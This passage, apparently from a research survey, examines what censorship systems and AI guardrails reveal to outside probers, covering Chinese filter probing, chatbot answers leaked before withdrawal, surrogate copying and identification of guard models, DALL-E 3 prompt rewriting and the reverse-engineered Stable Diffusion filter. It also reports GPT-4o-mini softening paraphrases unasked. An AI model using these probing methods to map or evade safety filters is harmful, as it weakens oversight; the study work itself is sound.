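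A classifier could produce these sequences. For example, it might give a text one point for each of ten suspicious fragments and act at six points. The program strips the text down until losing one more fragment would let the text through, then reports the remaining six as a rule. A different text could yield a different six, and ten fragments can form 210 sets of six, so this single threshold could appear in the results as 210 rules.

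This makes the total for translation harder to interpret. Youdao accounts for 9,414 rules, equal to about four-fifths of the total for all five services. If many of them are leftovers from a classifier, the total greatly overstates how many rules the companies wrote. Such leftovers make a poor list of banned words, but they could be good for training a surrogate. The filter acts on each one but would accept it if a little text were removed, so each lies right beside the decision boundary.

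The same problem had appeared on a small scale in the search study. Bing returned empty pages for only four of the combinations the program found, and all four were mostly nonsense with some sexual slang. One was the word "you" three times and an obscenity. The researchers suspected a classifier trained to detect searches for pornography. They hadn't seen classifiers used for real-time political censorship, and thought one would struggle to keep up with daily changes in what was politically sensitive. Youdao's results suggest that at least one company now uses a classifier for this purpose.

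Between 4% and 5% of the rules found at Tencent applied only some of the time. Lantern suggests that Tencent's servers may have held different versions of the list, or that the list may have been changing quickly. If half the servers enforce a rule and each query goes to a random server, a single test misses the rule half the time, and three tests all miss it one time in eight. A wrong answer in the middle of the halving does more damage, because the program then searches the wrong part of the text.

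Repeating the tests mostly solves this. In the search study, the program repeated each isolation twice, waiting an hour before each repeat, and accepted a rule only if the result held. If a repeat produced a shorter rule, the program started again from that one. If it produced anything else, the program gave up. Knockel and colleagues had the impression that this rarely happened, though they didn't keep count. Inconsistent enforcement at Tencent's level therefore slows probing and leaves a few rules uncertain, whereas a classifier changes what there is to recover.

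### Missing paragraphs in translated books

All these methods require being able to query the service again. *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* (Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr, 2023) looks for cuts in translated books, where the editing is finished and there is no service to query. Chinese publishers often cut passages from foreign books before publication without telling the reader, and sometimes without telling the author.

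Their program machine-translates the Chinese edition back into English. A language model then turns each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program pairs original and back-translated paragraphs to maximize their overall similarity, ignoring pairs below a minimum similarity. It then matches sentences the same way within each pair of paragraphs. It marks sentences without a match as possibly cut and sentences with a weak match as possibly altered, and a person checks them.

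Streisand and colleagues demonstrated this on one chapter of Sabina Knight's *Chinese Literature: A Very Short Introduction*. The Chinese edition lacked 31 sentences, including five whole paragraphs, counting each sentence once for every topic it covered. Fourteen were about Gao Xingjian, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2000, and another mentioned the censorship of books.

The program makes mistakes when a translator splits one sentence into two, because it matches only one half and reports the other as missing. The demonstration also doesn't measure how many cuts the program overlooks. Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show why a sentence was removed. A publisher may have cut it to save space, and nobody can test this by resubmitting the chapter with one name changed.

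The tool compares meanings instead of exact words, so it could find a point missing from an answer that a guardrail had completely reworded, provided the prober had something close to the original. By 2023 a general chatbot could already do part of this. When the researchers gave ChatGPT a passage and a translation with parts cut, it pointed out what was missing and suggested censorship and a wish for brevity as possible reasons.

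### From censored searches to AI guardrails

These studies show that silently deleting text does little to hide the policy from someone who supplied the text. Small teams with no inside access recovered tens of thousands of rules by sending ordinary queries. The same approach should work on any guardrail that edits according to a word list and accepts text from the user, such as the keyword filters described earlier.

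Exact recovery is less likely to carry over to guardrails based on classifiers, as the results from Youdao and Bing suggest. Even a small amount of context makes a filter's rules harder to infer. Jingdong's filter censored the Chinese word for "gun" on its own but not within the word for "net gun", which a plain keyword rule cannot explain. The censorship researchers also had an unusually good starting point in half a million old keywords, because Chinese companies often reuse blocklists and programmers have taken lists with them to new employers. Someone probing an AI guardrail could start from public collections of harmful prompts, but would have less reason to expect a match.

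Political rules also go out of date quickly, since they follow the news. Rules about weapons or self-harm probably change more slowly, so what a prober learns about them may stay accurate longer, at least until the provider retrains the classifier.

The hardest part of testing a chatbot for deleted text is knowing what its reply should contain. A translation should contain every sentence of the original, and a search for "microsoft" should find something, but most questions to a chatbot have no fixed answer. A chatbot's answers also change from one attempt to the next, so the filter checks different text each time. This may be why Chinese chatbots block the same prompts consistently but, as Lantern reports, block answers erratically. Knockel and colleagues suggest asking questions that contain their own answer. They cite the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who asked ChatGPT what religion the first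 Jewish president of the United States would be. ChatGPT replied that it was impossible to predict.

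## What do chatbots and guard models give away?

Asking a chatbot to paraphrase a sentence is another way to know what its reply should contain. The reply should keep the original meaning, so anything milder is an edit. Often the model itself softens the sentence while writing it, without a separate guardrail, because developers train models to be polite as well as to refuse harmful requests. Such edits can reveal what training taught the model to avoid, but not a written list of rules.

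### Softening that nobody asked for

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, measured this softening in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. They took 599 expressions, including many slurs, from slang dictionaries and found 23,347 sentences on the web that used them. They asked the model to paraphrase each sentence three times, using a prompt that didn't mention tone. It refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, or about one in 300.

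Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of 1,250 originals and one paraphrase of each, without knowing which was which. They used four levels, from 1 (formal or polite) to 4 (taboo).

| Rating of the original | Average change in level | Largest possible drop | Paraphrases rated at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | +0.16 | 0 | 87.1% |
| Informal | −0.38 | 1 | 51.8% |
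| Derogatory | −0.87 | 2 | 37.9% |
| Taboo | −1.7 | 3 | 15.6% |

The refusals reveal very little about most of these sentences. At a rate of one refusal in 300, knowing whether the model refused a sentence provides about 0.03 bits on average, by the entropy formula used earlier. Refusals only separate a few extremely offensive sentences from the rest. The paraphrases also distinguish among the rest, because the model changed some sentences much more than others.

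Suppose a prober thinks a model is equally likely to treat an unfamiliar slang term as taboo or as informal, and wants to find out which. In the experts' ratings, 84% of taboo sentences changed level, compared with 48% of informal ones, so seeing whether a paraphrase changed level would give the prober about 0.1 bits of information. If the choice were between taboo and polite, it would give about 0.4 bits. Both figures are several times the average for a refusal, and seeing how far the level dropped would add more information. The comparison is rough because the refusals came from the most offensive sentences and would be more informative for those sentences.

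The wording also shows which part of a sentence the model avoids. One of the published examples addresses someone with a slur and then crudely describes a sex act. All three paraphrases dropped the slur, but only two replaced the crude description. A prober might guess that the model avoids the slur more strongly, which a refusal of the whole sentence could not have shown. Three paraphrases are weak evidence, though, because the model also rewords harmless text. For example, one of the three changed "Hey" to "Hello".

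Part of the pattern in the table comes from the scale. A taboo sentence can drop three levels but an informal sentence can drop only one, so a model that softened every sentence by the same proportion would still change taboo sentences more. Dividing each average change by the largest possible drop gives 38% for informal sentences, 44% for derogatory ones and 57% for taboo ones. The model still softens sentences more when they are more offensive, but the differences are much smaller than in the raw averages.

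Inconsistent ratings could also make taboo sentences appear to get milder, since an expert who rated one too harshly would probably rate its paraphrase lower. But such errors should produce about as many apparent increases as decreases between any two levels. Ferrara and colleagues tested for this balance and found far more decreases than chance would explain.

It is harder to tell how much of the softening comes from safety training. The model also made informal sentences more formal, which a policy against harmful language wouldn't require. A model that merely tended to write standard English would also replace many slurs. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to training in safe and polite behaviour, which is plausible, but they didn't test a version of the model without that training.

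A prober would also have trouble measuring the softening with automated ratings, which can show its direction but are a poor guide to its size. The researchers had six small open models rate the same sentences, and the best model matched the experts' ratings only 52% of the time. All six models' ratings showed taboo sentences becoming milder, but the average drop ranged from 0.60 to 2.33 levels. Simpler classifiers trained on the experts' ratings did slightly better, reaching at most 55% accuracy.

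Refusals can be more common. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to translate toxic text and found that refusal was a key risk. Further training on translation made the model refuse less often. When a model refuses readily, a prober gets more information from refusals and has fewer edits to study.

GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and there seems to be no repeat of the paraphrase experiment on a newer one. The closest recent evidence concerns opinions rather than offensive words. In a user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) and found them significantly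 less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. These results make it plausible that newer models still soften what they write, but they don't show how a newer model would paraphrase an insult.

### Answers that arrive and then disappear

When a model softens its own answer, there is no harsher draft for the user to find, but a separate filter withdraws an answer that has already been written and, in some services, already sent to the user's computer.

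For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied five chatbots in March 2025: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 politically sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Their software typed these 240 queries into each service's web page five times, for a total of 6,000 conversations, and recorded the text on the screen and all the data that reached the browser.

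All five services could block a query on arrival, which the researchers call input blocking, and withdraw an answer after starting to send it, which they call output blocking. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, for example, the browser received a complete two-sentence answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

| Service | Queries blocked at least once, out of 240 | Text that reached the browser before output blocking | Average number of search links per query |
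|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | The full answer, with most of it hidden on the page | 23.6 |
| Kimi | 117 | Part of an answer, noticeably shorter than usual | 27 |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Nearly a full-length answer, on average | 18 |
| Qwen | 62 | Nearly a full-length answer, on average | 5.2 |
| Doubao | 14 | Most of an answer | 6 |

DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen sometimes showed the answer briefly before replacing it with an error message. A screen recording could have captured what appeared, but reading the rest required inspecting the browser's network traffic, which users can do on their own computers. The attacker Yao and colleagues describe could do the same, since this requires no access to the service's internal systems.

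Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes blocked a query after searching the web but before writing anything. Kimi did this 121 times, for 30 different queries. The browser had already received the search results by then, so a service that refused to discuss a subject could still send the user a list of places to read about it. Of the 33 website domains that appeared most often in search results across all five services, China's national firewall blocks seven, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

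These are severe cases of content leakage because the user doesn't have to infer the removed text. A service can prevent them by checking text before sending it, as Bedrock does by default.

The data also contained labels that reveal something about the policy. Qwen's error messages show whether the filter flagged the input or the output, which was ambiguous with some translation services. DeepSeek marks a normal ending as "stop" and a censored one as "content_filter", so a prober can tell whether a short answer was censored. Baidu-Chat sends a safety field that is usually 0 or 1, but is 2 when the page suggests changing the subject.

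Doubao attaches a risk number from 0 to 13. With 14 possible values, the number could carry up to 3.8 bits, compared with one bit for a plain pass or block. Every blocked conversation had the number 1, 5, 6 or 13, but it is unclear how the four differ. Qwen labels even the queries it allows. Its most common labels for the test questions were "Politics", "Censorship" and "Technology", and it also used others such as "Core Socialist Values". These labels may only describe the subject, so a prober could not assume that they influence blocking.

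The point where a withdrawn answer breaks off shows when the filter acted, but the trigger may have appeared much earlier. In the Qwen example, Xi's name appears in the first sentence, yet the whole answer arrived. If the name was the trigger, the filter either acted late or waited until the answer was finished. Many withdrawn answers at DeepSeek and Qwen were nearly full length, which suggests that such delays were common.

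Output blocking was also much less consistent than input blocking. When DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi or Qwen blocked an input, it did so on all five attempts, but only 29 of 349 output-blocked queries had their answers withdrawn every time. (There were only 240 different queries, so the 349 must count some of them once for each service.) A prober who asked only once could therefore miss the censorship, as with the rules that Tencent enforced only some of the time.

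This inconsistency can arise even if the filters don't behave randomly, because they check a new answer each time. Ablove and colleagues point out that the most consistently blocked questions almost force the model to mention a sensitive name or subject. DeepSeek, for example, can hardly say who leads China without mentioning Xi.

Inconsistent blocking makes the policy harder to learn for someone who sees only the screen, but it may make it easier for someone who can also read the withdrawn drafts. Asking one question five times might produce three answers that the filter rejected and two that it accepted, all on the same subject. These answers would be useful for training a surrogate because they lie on both sides of the decision boundary and share much of their content. They aren't before-and-after pairs, though, since the accepted answers are not edited versions of the rejected ones.

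Input blocking leaks less text, but it reveals some rules more clearly. Four of the services consistently blocked or allowed each question, so one attempt was usually enough to tell which. At DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen, the blocked questions were the same in simplified and traditional Chinese but largely different in English. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed territory in English but usually answered them in full in either form of Chinese. A prober could learn all this from refusals alone, so in this study a consistent refusal could be more useful for mapping the policy than an answer that vanished only some of the time.

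The leaks may no longer exist. All five companies changed their services during 2025, and sending less data to the browser would be a fairly simple fix.

### Can an outsider copy a guardrail?

Individual drafts and labels reveal parts of a policy. Yao and colleagues tried to reproduce a whole policy by training a surrogate model on a commercial chatbot's responses. They did this for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each time starting from the small Llama model that refused to translate toxic text. They report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 and a cost of less than $85.

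The price covers the fees for querying ChatGPT during a run of 600 training steps. It excludes the computer, which had four professional graphics cards, but still shows that the queries themselves were affordable. The claim about matching rules is much weaker than it sounds.

Yao and colleagues' rule matching rate measures how well the surrogate's choices match the chatbot's on a multiple-choice questionnaire about values, covering nine areas of philosophy and ethics. It does not count recovered rules. Most chatbots probably agree on many such questions before any copying. If two unrelated chatbots each gave the conventional answer 95% of the time, independently of each other, they would agree on at least 90% of the questions. The published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what Llama would have scored before training. Even a perfect score would not show whether the surrogate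 had learned which words a filter masks or which requests it blocks.

The researchers also compared how harmful the answers were. They used one set of jailbreaks, which are meant to get around a model's safety training, and one set of prompt injections, which are meant to override its instructions. Several other models scored the answers, and lower scores mean less harm. The table shows the scores from two of these models, Meta's guard model LlamaGuard and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

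| Chatbot | Jailbreaks, scored by LlamaGuard: original | Jailbreaks, scored by LlamaGuard: copy | Injections, scored by GPT-4o: original | Injections, scored by GPT-4o: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.528 | 0.470 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.490 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.570 | 0.560 |

The copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as the original on jailbreaks, so it had not reproduced most of the protection. The copies came much closer on injections, where GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored them slightly lower than the originals. The choice of prompts and judge therefore strongly affects how successful the copying appears.

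Similar averages would not prove that the copying had worked, either. If two chatbots each gave harmful answers to a different 20 prompts out of 100, their average scores could be identical even though they had treated 40 prompts differently. Fidelity, which counts agreement case by case, would be a better measure. The closest test in the study measured how well the copies could distinguish hostile prompts from harmless ones, which they did with 84–90% accuracy. They were therefore fairly good detectors of hostile prompts, but this doesn't show that they made the same mistakes as the chatbots, as faithful copies would.

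The most successful surrogates also learned from an unusual source: numerical marks that the chatbot gave to their answers, not a guardrail's edits. Yao and colleagues trained another version on the chatbot's own safe answers, which are closer to what an ordinary user sees. For ChatGPT and jailbreaks, that version scored 0.279 with LlamaGuard as the judge, barely better than the 0.285 scored by an older copying method trained in a similar way.

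It is also unclear how much of the behaviour the surrogates copied came from guardrails. A commercial chatbot's behaviour depends on both the model's training and any guardrails around it, and the experiment could not separate the two. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that the guardrail itself accounted for 0%, 41–45% or 99% of a system's refusals, depending on the setting. A surrogate could therefore imitate a chatbot quite well while reproducing almost nothing of its guardrail.

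The study also doesn't test whether edits leak more than refusals. Its description of a guardrail includes masking and substitution, but the experiments don't establish that any of the three chatbots was editing its answers in these ways. They also don't include a version of a chatbot that could only block. The results support the more modest conclusion that an outsider can cheaply train a small model to handle some hostile prompts more as a commercial chatbot does.

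### Which guardrail is it?

Two other groups got clearer results on a narrower task. They tried to find out whether a guardrail was present and which one it was, rather than copy it.

The copying study did not separate the guardrail's behavior from the model's. Hackett and Garraghan (2026) worked on this in *Behind the Refusal*, using only the responses that a customer could see. They detected the presence of a guardrail with 100% accuracy and distinguished its refusals from the model's own with an average F1 score of 98%. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 100% is perfect.

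The security company Mindgard carried out the work with Lancaster University and summarizes it in *Behind the Refusal* (2026). The researchers combined nine guardrails with six ways of presenting a block and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), making 162 test systems. Each detection took 40 prompts, and the F1 score comes from 100 further prompts not used for detection. Separation was perfect for five of the nine guardrails.

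The method also raised no false alarms on systems without a guardrail, but there were probably few of these, since the study used only three models. A language model that judged from the responses whether a guardrail was present was 86% accurate and raised false alarms on a third of the unguarded systems. If there was only one unguarded system per model, that was a single false alarm. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the new method can detect guardrails than that it avoids false alarms.

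The researchers could also tell roughly which of three kinds of content a guardrail looked for: prompt injections, jailbreaks or toxic language. Their findings broadly matched the vendors' descriptions. Refusals therefore leaked some of the policy, but only at a very coarse level, such as whether a guardrail checks for toxic language rather than which sentences it considers toxic.

*Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents AP-Test, a method for checking whether a chatbot uses a given open guard model, meaning one that anybody can download. The researchers tested it for four guard models: WildGuard and three generations of LlamaGuard. They built 11 chatbots with each of two language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. One of the 11 had no guardrail, and the other ten each had a different one. AP-Test was correct every time, whether the guardrail checked inputs or outputs.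 It also made no mistakes on 36 chatbots that covered every combination of six options for the input guardrail and six for the output guardrail, including none.

Perfect accuracy is less surprising for identifying a system than for copying one, because identification requires so little information. Distinguishing 11 possible systems takes only about 3.5 bits, so in principle four yes-or-no answers could be enough. Once the prober knows which open guard model a chatbot uses, they can download it and query it privately instead of reconstructing its decision boundary from the chatbot's responses. That may or may not help an attacker defeat the guardrail.

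The downloaded model may differ from the one in use, because developers often adapt open guard models and AP-Test deliberately counts an adapted version as a match. It recognised two guardrails that NVIDIA had built from LlamaGuard. A prober who downloaded the original LlamaGuard would have the model those guardrails were built from, but it might disagree with them on borderline cases. The prober would also lack any thresholds or extra rules that the developer had added.

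AP-Test works only for guard models that the prober already suspects and can obtain. Yang and colleagues did not test keyword filters or closed commercial guardrails, and they say closed guardrails are harder to identify. They argue that open guardrails are common enough to matter, noting that one generation of LlamaGuard had more than 335,000 downloads in March 2025, but downloads don't show how many public chatbots use it.

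All the guardrails in both identification studies blocked content instead of editing it, so probers can identify a guardrail even if it never returns edited text. Edits with a distinctive form could make identification even easier. IBM's public manual includes the notice "[Potentially harmful text removed]", so a prober who saw it in a chatbot's answer could probably identify the filter after a single query.

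## What do image generators give away?

An image service can act on a request at four points, and what the user gets back depends on which one it is.

| Point | What the user may get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | An error, sometimes with a category | Google's code 29310472, for a celebrity in the prompt |
| Prompt rewriting | A picture, sometimes with the new prompt | "A political leader" in place of "Kim Jong-un" |
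| Generation | A picture that departs from the request, or a refusal in words | A second, less suggestive attempt at the same scene |
| Image check | An error, a blank picture or fewer pictures than requested | A black image |

Only rewriting can produce a before-and-after pair in words, and the user has that pair only if the service displays the new prompt.

### DALL-E 3 and its revised prompts

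DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2023, did display the rewritten prompt. In ChatGPT, the user typed a request and the language model GPT-4 wrote the prompt for the image generator. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this step added detail to vague requests, removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and specified attributes of people that the user had left open. The system card includes three pairs of original requests and rewritten prompts, shortened here.

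| Request | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii | A political leader on a beach in Hawaii |
| Lebron James as a jockey | A professional basketball player as a jockey |
| Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit | a well-respected elderly black politician in a Black Panther suit |

These pairs show the trigger almost as clearly as a mask would, because the words around the name stay the same. In the third pair, the rewriter also left a Marvel superhero's name unchanged. A prober could take this as weak evidence that the rule covered real people and not film characters, but it is only one example, and OpenAI said it also transformed or refused some requests to avoid copyright and trademark problems.

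Many of the changes had nothing to do with policy. In the basketball example, the rewriter also turned "Kentucky derby" into "the Kentucky Derby". Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which covers DALL-E 3 on Azure, shows a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline expanded to 86 words, with all six original words kept and a setting sun and Mount Rainier added. A prober looking for rules about names would therefore have learned more from deleted words than from added ones.

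Rules about people in general worked by adding descriptions to the prompt, so the additions showed what the rules were. Early versions of DALL-E 3 tended to draw people who were white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to describe a wider range of people. The rewriting sometimes went too far, as when it placed a "middle-aged Filipino man" and a young white woman among the potato citizens in a scene about tiny potato kings. Nothing in the scene called for either person, so the rule was easy to guess.

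The rewriter was also an imperfect guide to OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI scored several versions on how well they followed its guidelines for rewriting. The version it deployed scored 64.0, while versions with a second rewriting step reached 77.1. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI chose the simpler design for speed and user experience. Anyone reconstructing the guidelines from rewritten prompts would therefore have copied the rewriter's mistakes too.

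Developers who used DALL-E 3 through its programming interface, or API, received the rewritten prompt in a field called revised_prompt. OpenAI's guide, as a developer quoted it in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, described the rewriting as automatic and partly "for safety reasons". Developers could not switch it off, but the guide suggested how to ask for less added detail, which would have made any safety edits easier to see.

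In another forum thread, *Worried about being banned*, a developer noted that a request ending in an error returned no revised prompt. A user in the same thread complained that the prompt "cross-stitch giraffe" produced a content-policy warning every time. Without a revised prompt, the user couldn't tell whether those words, something the rewriter added, or the finished picture had triggered the filter.

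The gap was large for the requests a prober would care about most. OpenAI ran 500 prompts from early testing that were likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image component refused another 29.0%. Only the remaining 37.2% produced a picture, so an interface that returned no revised prompt with an error could have shown one for at most that share.

A prober may not have needed the pairs. The rewriter followed a system prompt, hidden text that tells a chatbot how to behave, and The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reported on its contents. If that text was genuine, it gave the instructions directly, including any that a prober's test prompts would not have triggered.

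### What OpenAI and Google return now

Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026, and OpenAI retired it in May. Its successors, the GPT Image models, return no revised prompt when a developer calls them directly, according to OpenAI's API reference, *Images*.

OpenAI's *Image generation* describes a second route. A developer can ask a chat model for a picture, and the chat model rewrites the request, passes it to the image model and returns the new wording. In OpenAI's example, the request is for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", and the revised prompt makes clear that the otter is wearing the scarf. OpenAI says the rewriting is meant to improve performance and doesn't mention safety.

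However, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows that safety rewriting continues elsewhere in the company's system. This generator has a thinking mode, which reasons about a request before drawing. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn hostile requests into safe ones, then tested the generator with and without thinking mode on prompts designed to produce forbidden images.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
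|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Images that broke the rules and that the checks caught | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Safe outcome in the end | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The final safety figures are nearly identical, but in about 15 of every 100 attempts, thinking mode replaced a block with an acceptable picture. Whether that gives more away depends on whether the prober sees the new wording and can compare it with the original request. Without it, they have only a picture that doesn't match what they asked for, which is much harder to interpret. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its revised_prompt field would show a change made for safety.

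When OpenAI's current service blocks a request, the error can include whether the block happened at the input or output stage and a broad category such as harassment or violence. That would have partly answered the question about the giraffe. OpenAI withholds the classifiers' internal labels and scores, and it advises developers to show end users a generic message.

Google's services return more detail about blocks. According to Google Cloud's safety guide for Gemini's image models, the developer receives a normal text reply if the model itself declines. If a filter stops the prompt, the reply contains a reason for the block. If a filter stops the picture, the reply ends with a different marker, such as IMAGE_SAFETY. A developer can therefore tell from the reply whether the model or a guardrail refused. Hackett and Garraghan needed 40 prompts per system to work this out for chatbots.

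Depending on the settings, the reply can also include a numeric code for a category. Google publishes the key, which has 23 codes in 13 categories. Counting a pass as one more outcome, a response could carry up to 4.6 bits of information. The key alone shows something about how the policy works. For example, vulgarity has a code for prompts but none for pictures, and two codes both mean sexual content in a finished picture. Google doesn't explain how those two differ.

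Even so, a category code reveals less about individual words than a rewritten prompt does. If a prober asked for a group portrait of eight named people, a rewriter that replaced only the protected names would reveal which ones were protected in a single attempt, as would masking those names. A celebrity code would reveal only that at least one of the eight was protected.

Imagen, Google's earlier line of image models, gave users still more feedback. Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* announced that all Imagen models would shut down as early as August 17, 2026. By default, Imagen left out any picture that failed the check, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. A user who asked for four pictures and received two knew that the filter had removed the other two. The number of pictures returned could be anything from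 zero to four, so it could carry up to 2.3 bits of information. It also gave the user a rough idea of how often that prompt led to forbidden pictures, which a single verdict cannot do.

On request, Imagen also returned scores for the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, in categories such as violence and illegal drugs. These scores only partly revealed how the filters worked. Google Cloud notes that the scored categories don't correspond one to one with the filters. Imagen scored health but didn't block anything based on that score, and it kept the scores for some sensitive filters private. It also returned scores for the pictures it delivered but not for the ones it removed, so a prober could see how it rated acceptable pictures but not how far a rejected one exceeded the limit.

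Imagen also had a prompt rewriter, though Google presented it as a way to improve quality. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the API returned the new prompt only if the original was shorter than 30 words. Each picture got its own rewritten prompt. When Google asked for two paintings of a raccoon in formal clothes, one prompt specified a tuxedo and the other a suit with a black jacket. A safety rewriter that worked this way would have given a prober up to four rephrasings per request, so the 14 rephrasings in the earlier example could have been collected in four requests.

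### Changes the user must infer from the picture

Some edits leave no text for users to inspect. DALL-E 3 had a classifier that looked for sexually suggestive images. According to OpenAI, when the classifier found one, the system resubmitted the prompt with a special flag, and the classifier steered the generator away from images that might trigger it. On prompts chosen to provoke unintended suggestive images, the rate of such images fell to 0.7%. OpenAI published examples of the first and second attempts side by side, but ordinary users received only the second.

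The user can still compare the picture with the request, which works best when the request leaves little doubt about what the picture should contain. In the best-known case, from February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and received soldiers of several ethnicities. Users could tell that something in the system was adding variety, because they hadn't asked for it and the history made it implausible. They couldn't have told this from a varied group of present-day doctors, which could have appeared by chance.

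Google stopped Gemini from drawing people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. This confirmed the rule that users had inferred, but not how the system applied it. The service could have added words to the prompt, training could have changed what the model drew by default, or software could have chosen among several finished pictures. All three would look the same to users. With DALL-E 3's potato kings, the rewritten prompt included the extra people, so the rewriting step had clearly added them.

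Pictures are also noisier evidence than text. Image models leave things out or misplace them for reasons unrelated to safety, and OpenAI still lists precise composition among its models' weaknesses, so a missing object may have been deliberately removed or left out by mistake. Blurring the offending area would show where the picture had been censored, as masking a word does in text, but the OpenAI and Google manuals describe withholding whole pictures instead.

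### The filter whose code was public

In 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. It came with a filter that replaced unacceptable pictures with black ones, and the developers published the filter's code without documenting it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out what the filter did by reading the code, and their paper, *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, gives the most complete account of an image filter's policy.

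The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts both pictures and text into lists of numbers, or vectors, so that a picture and a fitting caption end up pointing in similar directions. It compares the picture's vector u with stored vectors c₁ to c₁₇, each of which represents a forbidden concept. The comparison is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, cᵢ) = (u · cᵢ) / (|u| |cᵢ|),

which is 1 when the two point the same way. If the cosine exceeds the threshold for any one of the 17 concepts, the picture is black. Three further vectors represent concepts that call for special care. A picture close to one of those lowers the other thresholds, which makes the filter stricter.

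The code contained the vectors and thresholds but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues looked for the words by running lists of likely ones through CLIP and checking whether the resulting vectors matched the stored ones. Someone with a stolen file of scrambled passwords can do the same by scrambling common passwords and looking for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. They also recovered two of the three special-care concepts exactly and came close on the third.

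All 17 concepts were sexual, and the three special-care concepts all referred to children. The filter had no concept for violence or gore. The researchers later learned of a plain list of the concepts in a little-known public repository. It confirmed their results, except that it had five special-care concepts instead of three. The developers told the researchers they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit language. Rando and colleagues thought this aim was reasonable but that the secrecy did more harm, because people who built on Stable Diffusion couldn't tell that the filter ignored violence.

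This differed from probing a remote service because anyone with the code could run the filter privately, as with a downloaded guard model. The decision boundary was therefore never secret, and the hidden words only explained what it was meant to block. Each guess at those words also returned a precise similarity to each concept, whereas a remote prober who received a black picture would know only that at least one concept had matched.

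When the researchers requested a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter wrongly blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The similarities showed that the filter had no rule about Trump and that CLIP happened to place pictures of him near the concept "NSFW" (not safe for work). Without the code, the blocks would have looked like the result of such a rule.

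### How much does a visible prompt add?

No published study appears to isolate how much a prober gains from seeing the rewritten prompt. *SneakyPrompt* (2023) showed that an automated search can find prompts that get past an image filter using only the filter's verdict, and later searches also use the stated reason for rejection. Such a search can therefore succeed without the rewritten prompt, but these results don't measure whether seeing it would make the search shorter.

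OpenAI currently offers the same image models through two routes. In one, a chat model rewrites the prompt and returns the revised version. The other is a direct call, which skips the rewriting and so returns no revised prompt. If probers learned more through one route than the other, the difference could come from the rewriting itself rather than from seeing the revised prompt. A cleaner test would send every request through the chat model, save the revised prompts and show them to only half of the probers. Comparing how many rules each group recovered from the same number of requests would then show how much seeing the revised prompt helps.

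## Can the removed content be inferred from the sanitized version?

A reader who has only the edited version, like the colleague who received Zaid's masked message, can look for clues in the words the guardrail left, the shape of the gap and, if they can find one, a differently edited copy of the text.

### From 240 singers to one

Suppose a choir of 240 members publishes a notice with the singer's name masked: "###### will sing the alto solo again this spring." The choir has 60 altos. "Again" means the singer has had the solo before, and old concert programmes list 12 altos who have. If the filter prints one hash mark per letter, the name has six letters, and only Esther, Miriam and Sandra among those 12 fit.

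The choir's sponsor then reprints the notice using another filter: "{NAME}, who now drives in from Leeds, will sing a solo this spring." The first filter had cut the clause about Leeds. Of the three remaining singers, only Miriam lives in Leeds.

| Clue | Singers still possible | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|
| "alto" | 60 | 2.0 |
| "again", with the old programmes | 12 | 2.3 |
| Six hash marks | 3 | 2.0 |
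| "Leeds", from the second copy | 1 | 1.6 |

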